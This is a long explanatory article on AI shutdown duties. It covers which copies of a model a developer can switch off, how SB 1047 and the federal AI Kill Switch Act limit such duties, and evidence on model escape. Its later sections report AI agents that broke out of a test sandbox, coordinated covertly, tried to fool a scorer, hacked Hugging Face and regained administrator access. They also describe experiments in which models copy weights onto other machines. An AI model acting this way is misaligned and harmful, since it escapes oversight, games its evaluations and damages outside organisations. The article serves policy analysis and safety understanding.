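# Why a duty to shut down AI models cannot reach copies outside the developer's control

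## What is a copy of an AI model, and which copies can its developer switch off?

A shutdown duty is a legal duty to be able to stop an AI model, or to stop it when ordered. Since 2024, U.S. legislators have proposed such duties for the companies that build the most powerful models. The MP Alex Sobel has backed a related power for the British government, as Computer Weekly reported in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. The worry behind these proposals is that a model able to act on its own might do serious damage before anyone could intervene. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users' access and shut it down.

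An AI model is closer to a file than to the single machine that the popular term "kill switch" suggests. Copies of it can exist at the same time on computers that belong to different owners. The developer can stop some copies with a command and can get others stopped by asking, but has no means of stopping the rest. Whether the developer can stop a copy, and how, depends on who holds the file and who runs the computer it is on.

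### Weights, copies and instances

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To train the model, a company runs a program that processes huge quantities of text and adjusts the weights until they give good predictions of what comes next. The software that reads the finished weights and does the arithmetic is short by comparison, and good versions of it are free to download. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can therefore run the model (a process called inference) with or without the company that trained it.

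Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, gives an idea of the sizes involved. It has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to the *Kimi K3* model card, and the chipmaker AMD (2026) puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection, which many offices have, would carry it in about three and a half hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and the original stays where it was, so its owner does not find anything missing.

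Running the file is much harder than copying it. The arithmetic has to run on accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of calculation, and the weights have to be held in the accelerators' own fast memory. Kimi K3 needs all its weights loaded, even though it uses only some of them at a time. Most of them are divided into 896 blocks, called experts, and the model uses only 16 experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), but different tokens need different experts. AMD's tested set-up spreads the model over eight accelerators with 288 gibibytes of memory each, and the weights alone fill about 191 gibibytes on each. This requires a specialised server, which is far more powerful than an office computer but far smaller than a data centre.

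The hardware needed to run a model falls quickly as the model gets smaller. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a model with 27 billion weights on a single accelerator. Even large models take far less hardware to run than to train. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper about cutting the electricity to a dangerous system, infer from this that more places could run a model than could have trained it, and that these places are smaller and harder to spot.

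A copy of an AI model is one stored or running set of its weights. An instance is one running session of the model, and many instances can run from a single copy. The server AMD describes, for example, holds Kimi K3 in memory once and can work on up to 64 texts at a time. Ending an instance leaves the copy loaded and ready for the next user. Ending every instance and unloading the weights from the accelerators still leaves the file on a disk, from which the host can load it again. A shutdown in the usual sense leaves that file in place, and the House bill would require a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown order. A copy "falls silent" when no instance is running from it and whoever runs the machine has blocked new ones.

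### Developers and hosts

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The host is whoever operates the computers on which a copy runs. Users rarely notice when the host is not the developer, since the same model gives much the same answers wherever it runs.

A model's developer and its host can be different companies, and this can vary even within one cloud company. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can reach Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, through two services. Anthropic's documentation lists Anthropic as the operator of Claude Platform on AWS, which makes it both developer and host there. It lists AWS as the operator of the other service, Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic is only the developer. Bedrock keeps each model company's models in a dedicated account, and AWS tells its customers in *Does Amazon Bedrock share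 input and output data with model providers* that the model companies have no access to those accounts.

For a shutdown duty, it is useful to divide copies of a model into controlled copies, which the developer can stop itself or have stopped under a contract, and outside copies, which it cannot. An outside copy is a released copy if the developer gave out the weights on purpose, and a lost copy if the weights left without its permission.

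### The places a copy can be

A developer can switch off the copies in its own data centres by command, without any outsider's agreement, and its engineers already start and stop copies every day as demand changes. But there is no single switch. According to Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a strong AI system runs across many computers, and a company has to stop all of them. It also has to know what it is running. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shut down a family of research models after a security incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had reported all the family's workloads stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July the company shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that had been drawing little traffic. Every shutdown command worked, but the list of what was running was incomplete, which caused the delay.

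A copy hosted by a cloud partner stops when the partner switches it off, so the developer needs a contract with the partner and has to ask it to act. In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic received the order on 12 June, according to the company statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and concluded that it had to disable both models for everyone. Amazon's Bedrock service had been offering Fable 5 from Virginia and Stockholm since the model's launch three days earlier (Channy, 2026). Anthropic could not switch off those copies itself. Amazon told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to the notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos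 5 Access* (2026).

Amazon posted that notice about four hours after the order reached Anthropic, according to the time stamp in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). This is decent evidence that a developer can get its partners' copies switched off the same evening. It is weaker evidence about partners that don't want to cooperate, because Amazon knew of the government order and had no reason to resist it. A partner that faced large losses or doubted the emergency could take longer, and the developer could then only sue over the contract.

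Some customers will not accept a copy that another company can switch off, so they license the weights and run them on their own machines or a contractor's. The best-documented example is the U.S. Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), which has used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift its contractual ban on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Part of the official reasoning was that Anthropic might disable the model during a military operation. Anthropic sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has provided the model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or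 shut down" the copy or see what users type. It also cannot update the model remotely, because a new version means training a new model and handing it over for testing. Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its ban on the two uses.

These facts about control are about as well established as a court record makes them, although most came from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, and the company had every interest in showing that it held no hidden switch. The department had the opposite interest and, with its contractors, ran the systems in question, yet it did not rebut the evidence. By the end of the case, its lawyers no longer relied on the argument that Anthropic could shut the model down mid-operation. They argued instead that a future version might arrive already sabotaged.

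Stopping a copy like this requires the customer's agreement or a court order against the customer. The customer can stop it without the developer. In March, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, though a court blocked the ban later that month. The department feared that a developer able to switch off its model would be a weakness in the department's supply chain, but a shutdown duty requires developers to have that ability.

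A licence may also allow a customer to change the model, but whether the developer can shut down the altered copy depends more on where it is kept than on the change itself. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new material, so that it gets better at some task or refuses fewer requests, and it produces a new file of weights. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses its weights for private deployment to a mid-sized firm. The firm fine-tunes them for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent in a rented part of someone else's data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the altered agent or its hardware, so when the agent starts breaking into utilities and hospitals, the developer cannot stop it. The owner of the data centre could, and so could the firm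 if the agent were not feeding it false logs. If the firm had instead fine-tuned the model on the developer's own service, as some developers allow, the developer would still hold the altered copy and could stop it with a command.

Anyone who has a model's published weights can run it. Moonshot, for example, released the full Kimi K3 weights under its own licence for people to download, run and build on. A developer that regrets such a release can take down its download page, but that only slows the making of new copies, since everyone who already has the file can keep running and sharing it. The developer can also sue a user it believes has broken the licence, but only one user at a time and only if it knows who they are. TJ Marlin, the head of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, told Computer Weekly that bad actors "can run open or foreign copies no US order can reach". That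 is true of orders addressed to the developer, which can't switch off copies that other people run, but a court can order an American company that openly runs a published model to stop.

Unlike a published file, a stolen or leaked one was released without the developer's agreement, and the developer may not know about it. The developer has no contract to enforce, can't send a shutdown request unless someone has traced the host, and needs a defendant to go to court. If the thief runs the file on rented machines, the company renting them out could cut the thief off, but the developer can only present its evidence to that company and can't order it to act.

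A copy might also move itself to another machine. A language model normally cannot see its own weights. It takes in text and puts out text, and it affects the world only when another program turns its output into actions, such as running a command on a computer. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model therefore cannot copy itself the way a program copies a file. It can do so only through tools, and only if those tools reach a machine where the weights are stored. In tests by Air and colleagues, models available only through a developer's online service could not transfer their own weights, while models whose files were on the test machine could. After a successful transfer, the developer is in the same position as after a theft, except that the owner of the new host may not know about the copy either, in which case there is nobody to ask to shut it down.

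### Three things that people call escape

In July 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's agents, models set up to carry out tasks with tools, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. The German broadcaster DW wrote that the agent had managed to "escape containment", and Computer Weekly used nearly the same words. The phrase is a fair description of a broken sandbox, the closed environment in which the test was supposed to stay. But it also gives the impression that the model had moved somewhere else, and whether a model has moved is crucial for a shutdown. The word "escape" is used for three different situations.

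In the July case, agents acted on outside systems while the model itself ran on the developer's computers. The developer can stop such an agent with a command, which also ends any action in progress because the next step needs new output from the model. But stopping the agent does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI stopped the test, but its staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on its systems, and Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials. Marlin told Computer Weekly that killing the agent does not undo the flaws it has found or the foothold it has gained.

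In the second situation, the agent or a person has left a program on another machine. An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, an ordinary piece of software that sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands in its replies and sends back the results. The harness is small and needs no special hardware, so it can run on a rented server or a stranger's hacked computer and call the developer's service over the internet for every step. The model's weights stay where they were, even though the AI appears to be running on the other machine. If the developer closes the account or shuts the model down, the harness can no longer get replies from the model.

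Cutting off the developer's service leaves the harness on the machine, along with any passwords it holds, and someone could connect it to another company's model. Some products therefore target the agent's permissions instead of the model. Axios describes one from the software company MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Air and colleagues also showed how the second situation can turn into the third. The online models in their tests could not move their own weights, so the researchers asked them to install the published weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, on the target machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the attempts in which it did not refuse. Turning off Claude afterwards would not have affected the Qwen copy.

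In the third situation, the weights run on hardware that belongs to somebody else. Air and colleagues observed that each copy their models produced contained the full weights and did its own inference, so it depended on nothing outside once the transfer was complete. The developer has no account to close and no requests to refuse, so shutting down its own service does not affect the copy. In the strict sense, a copy escapes only when it reaches this situation because its weights left without permission, and that event creates a lost copy. A copy of published weights that someone runs at home is just as independent of the developer, but it has not escaped.

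### A worked example

Suppose that a fictional developer, Alder, has trained a model and that five copies of it exist. Two are at Alder's own sites. A cloud partner runs the third and sells access to it, under a contract that obliges the partner to stop the model when Alder asks. A licensed customer runs the fourth on its own machines, under a licence that restricts what the customer may do with the model but does not give Alder the right to have it stopped. A thief took the fifth. Alder's switch sends a stop command to every machine that Alder operates and sends the partner the agreed request to stop the third copy.

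| Copy | Host | What stopping it takes | When Alder presses the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Alder | Alder's command | Falls silent at once |
| Site 2 | Alder | Alder's command | Falls silent at once |
| Cloud partner | The partner | A request under the contract | Falls silent when the partner acts, perhaps within hours |
| Licensed customer | The customer | The customer's consent, or a court order against it | Keeps running |
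| Stolen copy | The thief, or whoever rents the thief machines | Finding the host, then a court or the police | Keeps running |

Three of the five copies stop running, two immediately and one after a delay that Alder does not control. These are the controlled copies. The customer's copy is a released copy, because Alder handed it over on purpose, and the thief's is a lost copy. If an agent running at Site 1 had broken into a hospital's network and left a harness there, the agent would stop and the harness would lose its connection to the model, but the hospital would still have to find the harness and change its passwords.

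Most of Alder's users would notice the shutdown, since nearly all of them reach the model through its own sites or the partner. But the number of users cut off is a poor measure of the danger removed. The thief may have only one instance running, and that instance may be the reason for the shutdown. Alder may also not know about the theft, in which case its engineers would count four copies, see three stop, and record the customer's as the only one still running.

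Alder could have secured control over only one of the two copies that keep running, the customer's. If the licence had required the customer to stop running the model on request, that copy would count as controlled, like the partner's. Alder would still depend on the customer to comply, and if it had no more access than Anthropic had at the Department of War, it could not see whether the customer had done so.

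## How do the laws and bills draw the line around controlled copies?

Whoever drafts a shutdown duty has to decide which copies it covers. Alder, for example, could not obey a duty to stop all five of its copies. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later, limited its duty to copies "controlled by a developer". The federal AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, has no such phrase. Its limits come from how it defines the companies it binds and from letting the government give orders only to those companies.

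### The early wording of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, wanted the developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. Later versions of the bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Nobody had built such a model by mid-2024. The most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June.

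Before starting to train such a model, the developer had to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill left the method to the developer. What the developer had to be able to stop depended on the definition of "full shutdown", and legislators rewrote that definition at least three times in 2024. (LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August.)

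The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A "person" could be an individual, a company or any other non-governmental group. If "a person" meant the developer, the duty covered Alder's own sites and any machines it rented, since the text included devices "remotely provided by agreement". If it meant anyone, Alder also had to be able to stop the thief's copy.

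On the wide reading, a company covered by the duty could never publish its weights, because it could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded. This alarmed open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would make developers answer for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and so discourage them from publishing.

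Wiener's side never defended the wide reading. In May 2024 the bill's supporters said the duty lasted while the model was in the developer's possession and ended once the developer had published it. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Wiener promised changes to the bill to meet open-source concerns, including a change to the shutdown requirement. But the words "of a person" stayed in the text until 5 June, so critics who took them literally had a valid objection.

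### How "controlled by a developer" got into the bill

On 5 June the California Legislature published a version of the bill with two changes. First, a full shutdown now covered machines belonging to the model's original developer or to "a person that operates a computing cluster", meaning a large group of linked machines that can train AI. Second, it no longer included copies held under a licence that the licensor had not granted "on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not negotiated separately. This describes a public licence, the kind that comes with published weights and that anyone can accept by downloading the file. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a commentary on state legislation, the exemption responded to concerns that only the developers of closed models could meet the requirement.

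This exemption covered only published copies, so it did not extend to stolen ones, for which the thief has no licence. Read literally, the definition of a full shutdown included a stolen copy running in a big rented data centre, since it counted machines in large computing clusters. This was probably an accident. The bill also required cluster operators to be able to shut down machines that customers used for training, and one definition seems to have served both duties. Still, for about two weeks California had a text that excused developers from stopping published copies but arguably included some stolen ones in its definition of a full shutdown.

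The Chamber of Commerce called the new exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". On 18 June the Assembly committee proposed a simpler definition, under which a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The bill's definition of a derivative included "an unmodified copy". A copy that a stranger had downloaded was therefore a derivative, but a full shutdown no longer included it because the developer did not control it.

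Under the bill's earlier text, most requirements did not apply to derivative models, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative no matter who held it. A developer could have trained a model, copied the file to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for derivatives as well as the original model. The shutdown duty then needed a limit, because it would otherwise have covered every derivative in the world.

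According to the committee's analysis, the amendments exclude derivatives "outside of the developer's control" and let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model instead of into the model itself. The analysis adds that the bill covers only "rogue models" that developers "themselves control" and that the open-source community "can rest easy".

The second item in the list, "a covered model", still had no qualifier, so an opponent could argue that a developer had to be able to stop the model itself wherever it ran. Startup groups kept objecting to the "kill switch" during the summer. According to FastDemocracy (2024), an Assembly committee approved further amendments on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, and the amended bill followed on 19 August. In the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), "any of the following" became "all of the following", and "a covered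 model" became "a covered model controlled by a developer". The California Legislature passed the definition in that form on 28 and 29 August.

The phrase entered the bill in June, for copies, and reached its final form on 19 August. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the late text, explains that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the copies other people use "are not controlled by the developer", so the shutdown requirement does not apply to them. Wiener also said in an interview that the duty does not follow a model once its developer has published it, and that shutdown was one of the worries people raised most. These statements all come from people who wanted the bill to pass and had reason to calm its critics. But they agree with one another and with the final wording, and the sequence of amendments would be hard to explain in any other way.

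### What "controlled" left open

The final bill did not define "controlled". The April and 5 June drafts had expressly counted machines that someone else provided by agreement, which included rented servers, but the final text dropped those words. Alder's two sites would have counted. The cloud partner's copy probably would have too, since Alder has a contractual right to have it stopped. But the partner could have argued that it controls the copy and Alder controls only the contract, and a court would have had to settle this.

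The duty did not cover the licensed customer's copy, and the customer would normally have had no duty of its own. SB 1047 put obligations on developers and on operators of computing clusters. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model became a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. The Assembly committee pointed out that much less fine-tuning can begin to change a model's behaviour, citing OpenAI's own account that changes start after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens and compared it with leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion. If those figures are about right, fine-tuning can begin to change a model with about one 65-millionth of the amount of text used to train it.

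In a hypothetical case where a mid-sized firm licenses a model, fine-tunes it for hacking and loses control of the resulting agent, neither the firm nor the original developer would have had a duty to be able to stop the agent. The original developer would not have controlled the copy, and the firm would have spent far too little to count as a developer.

SB 1047's requirements also did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal agency, according to the final text from the California Legislature. A contract like Anthropic's with the Department of War, which leaves the developer unable to stop the department's copy, would therefore have been exempt from the shutdown duty on two separate grounds.

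The bill left each developer to decide when to use its switch. The developer had to write a safety protocol that described "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown", and had to take into account the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The June version would also have let a court order a full shutdown after a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the definition of "full shutdown" would have limited such an order to copies the developer controlled.

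### Stolen and escaped copies

The whole argument about SB 1047's shutdown clause concerned published weights. Neither the committee's discussion of the clause nor the plain-language summary mentions thieves. Yet the duty covers only copies "controlled by a developer", which excludes stolen copies as well as published ones. Wiener's explanation, that a developer need not be able to shut down a model no longer in its possession, also fits both, although the only example Wiener gave was open source.

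Legislators knew that weights could get out. The bill's list of "artificial intelligence safety incidents" included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. A developer had to report such an incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. If a thief had taken Alder's model, Alder would have had to tell the state within three days, but would not have had to be able to shut down the thief's copy.

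The bill also tried to keep copies from leaving the developer's control. The April and 5 June drafts required cybersecurity protections to prevent, among other things, the "inadvertent release or escape of the model weights from the developer's custody". The final text required "reasonable" protections against "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model, and that clause no longer mentioned escape. Theft is plainly a kind of unauthorised access, but it is less clear whether the final wording covers a model that copies its own weights from a machine it had permission to use.

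Newsom said he objected to the bill because it regulated models by size and cost without regard to how people used them. He did not veto it over the wording of the shutdown clause, which remains the clearest attempt so far to write into law that a shutdown duty covers only copies the developer controls.

### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would leave most of the detail to the Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each "covered entity" to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps for less serious risks, such as slowing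 the model, disabling one of its capabilities or switching operations that depend on it to an earlier version.

The bill does not mention control of copies. Its first limit is the definition of a covered entity, which requires a company to meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". It must also, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

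These conditions leave out nearly everyone who might hold an outside copy. A thief running stolen weights in secret has no such revenue. A company that runs a licensed model only for its own staff offers it to nobody else. A laboratory that publishes weights but sells no hosted service does not meet the second condition, unless a download page counts as a "similar mechanism", which would be a strained reading. The bill also exempts anyone who runs or provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

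However, the definition does not require the company to have trained the model. A cloud company that runs another developer's model and sells access to it could be a covered entity if it earned enough from doing so. In this respect the federal bill could do more than SB 1047 did, because the government could directly order Alder's cloud partner to stop its copy, without relying on Alder's contract.

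If "such technology" in the revenue test means a particular model, the duty would not cover the newest models in their first months, because a model launched in June, for example, earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The drafters more likely meant a company's large AI models taken together. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, and could clarify which meaning applies.

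### The words "of such covered entity"

The second limit comes from the last four words of the requirement that a company be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". This wording causes no problem for a company that keeps its weights private. But many Chinese developers and some American ones sell access to a model and also publish its weights. Such a company is a covered entity because of its paid service, and the published model is in an ordinary sense "its" technology wherever it runs.

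If "of such covered entity" means technology the company operates, the duty covers the copies behind its paid service. If it means technology the company made or owns, the company must be able to shut down every downloaded copy, which it can't do. It would either be in breach from the day the rules took effect or have to stop publishing weights for its largest models.

The first reading is more likely. The definition of a covered entity is about operating a model and selling access to it, the required actions (ending access, suspending accounts) are things a service operator does, and courts are reluctant to read a statute as demanding the impossible. But the phrase "custody, control, or possession of a person" created the same ambiguity in California, and legislators took several months to remove it.

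The House bill leaves the question to the Secretary, who must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available" when updating the definitions. The bill does not specify how to weigh this, so the factor could justify either a rule that excludes published models or one that imposes stricter duties on them because they are published.

### Orders and the incidents that trigger them

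Besides imposing a standing duty to have a switch, the bill would let the Secretary order its use. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and find that a "covered incident" had taken place. An order could then require the company to respond in proportion to the incident. The list of possible actions is open-ended, so an order could go beyond a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

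The order binds only that company. The company must, "to the extent practicable", tell other operators and users of the model about the order and how it might affect them. The bill does not require those operators to do anything in response. If Alder received an order, it would have to tell its licensed customer, but the customer could keep the model running.

A covered incident is sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, concealment by the model from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a "loss-of-control scenario". In a loss-of-control scenario, the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. One listed example is a model "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights of such technology".

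This example is the closest the bill comes to addressing lost copies. A model has to get access to its weights before it can copy them, so an incident of this kind could occur while the developer still controlled every copy, and an order at that moment would work. But the company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and even a very large model's weights can be copied out within hours. The Secretary may learn of the incident sooner, and a sensible developer would stop the model without waiting for an order. If the weights have already been copied out, the order stops only the copies the developer still controls.

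The House bill's list of covered incidents does not include theft by a human, which SB 1047 counted as a safety incident. If a thief copied the weights without any help from the model, the House bill would not require the company to report it. If the stolen copy later killed ten people through conduct that nobody intended, that would be a covered incident. The Secretary could then order the developer to shut down the service its paying customers use, but the stolen copy would keep running. The requirement that an order be "proportionate" might prevent this, since the shutdown would not reduce the danger.

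Events count as incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because researchers regularly set up situations in which a model might try to copy itself or resist a shutdown, and they would stop if every positive result led to a federal order.

But the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's internal tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left that environment by breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still taking part in a structured test, a term the bill does not define. A real escape could easily begin during a test, since laboratories are more likely to give a model dangerous freedom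 there than in a product.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The federal government has already caused one complete shutdown without a shutdown law. Its export-control order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the order contained no instruction to do so. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and Americans lost access because of how Anthropic decided it had to comply.

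The order did not require a covered incident or a revenue threshold, and it took effect within hours. It worked because customers used the two models through services that Anthropic ran itself or could have a partner stop. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 at its launch, three days before the order, the order would have closed Anthropic's service and download page, but people abroad who already had the file would have kept using it. The quick result in June is therefore no evidence that such an order can reach copies outside Anthropic's control, because neither model had any.

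### Reporting laws and the European power of recall

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took a lighter approach and became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It contains no shutdown duty. A developer that includes a shutdown procedure in its framework must follow it, but the law does not require the framework to include one.

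SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", which leaves out weights the developer has already published. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, a much higher bar than SB 1047's. A developer would therefore not have to report a quiet theft under that heading if it hurts nobody at first, though this is the kind that leaves a lost copy running for a long time.

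New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It has no shutdown duty either. Under these laws, a state government can learn that something has gone wrong, but it gets no power to have a model switched off.

The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 93 allows the European Commission, where it is "necessary and appropriate", to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Restricting or withdrawing a model means stopping further supply, which a developer can do by closing its service or taking down its download page. A recall applies to copies that customers already have. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system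 to its provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use.

The European recall power comes from product law, where a manufacturer that has sold a faulty heater must try to get it back. It is the only power discussed here that is directed at copies in other people's hands. It could help with the licensed customer's copy, because Alder would have to ask the customer to stop and could point to the Commission's request. But a recall is defined as "aiming to achieve" its result, so it may fail. The definition also covers only systems "made available to deployers", meaning those who use them professionally, which excludes stolen copies. A European recall therefore extends to some released copies that the American texts leave out, but none of these texts covers lost copies.

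| Text | Whom it binds | Copies covered | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those "controlled by a developer" | The start of training, for having the switch; the developer's own protocol, for using it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, 2026) | Companies that operate a large model, offer it to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous year | Technology "of such covered entity", probably meaning copies the company runs | Federal rules, for having the switch; an order after a covered incident, for using it |
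| Commerce Department order (June 2026) | Anthropic | Those through which Anthropic gave access, including a partner's | The order itself, under export controls |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Large developers | No shutdown duty; security plans cover unreleased weights | A critical safety incident, for reporting |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Large developers | No shutdown duty | A safety incident, for reporting |
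| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | Those on the EU market, including copies already with customers | A request from the European Commission |

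## Have copies already got out, and can a model take itself out?

Copies of Meta's LLaMA model have been outside the company's control since someone leaked its weights in 2023. No model is known to have taken its own weights from its developer, although in the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Experiments suggest that models can now carry out most of the separate steps of an escape if someone has put the weights within their reach.

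### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model has to use a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, and on a research model of similar size that it never meant to release. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full hacking ability. The models worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection.

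Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that training had made the research model very persistent. Agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass. They found that a shared service for installing software packages let them leave notes for each other, and that flaws in it gave them a route to the internet.

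METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on this improvised message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

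OpenAI first thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions, which the agents guessed Hugging Face might store. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass a test, and copying themselves would not have helped.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one program to administrator access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had also taken passwords, private data and source code. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and credited the company's own AI tools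 with much of the detection.

Those tools included models with published weights. According to The Record, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked part of the work. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack with open-source models, so the defenders were benefiting from copies that no developer could switch off.

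An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd activity on the company's research network at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, eleven days had passed since the agents first got online that month, and the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about six. It had mostly died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not find out why they ended then. Stopping the remaining runs cut short a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network but came too late to help Hugging Face.

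OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had knocked out the package service by overloading it, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within a day.

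A legal duty to be able to stop a model would probably not have prevented any of this. OpenAI had that ability from the start, but its staff saw no reason to use it. A duty to monitor the models might have done more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI tuned that system with hindsight, so the estimate is probably generous. The company now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic.

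On 19 July a different OpenAI model, in a separate test run, found code and key material that the earlier agents had left in the package service. It used them to make itself an administrator again.

### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

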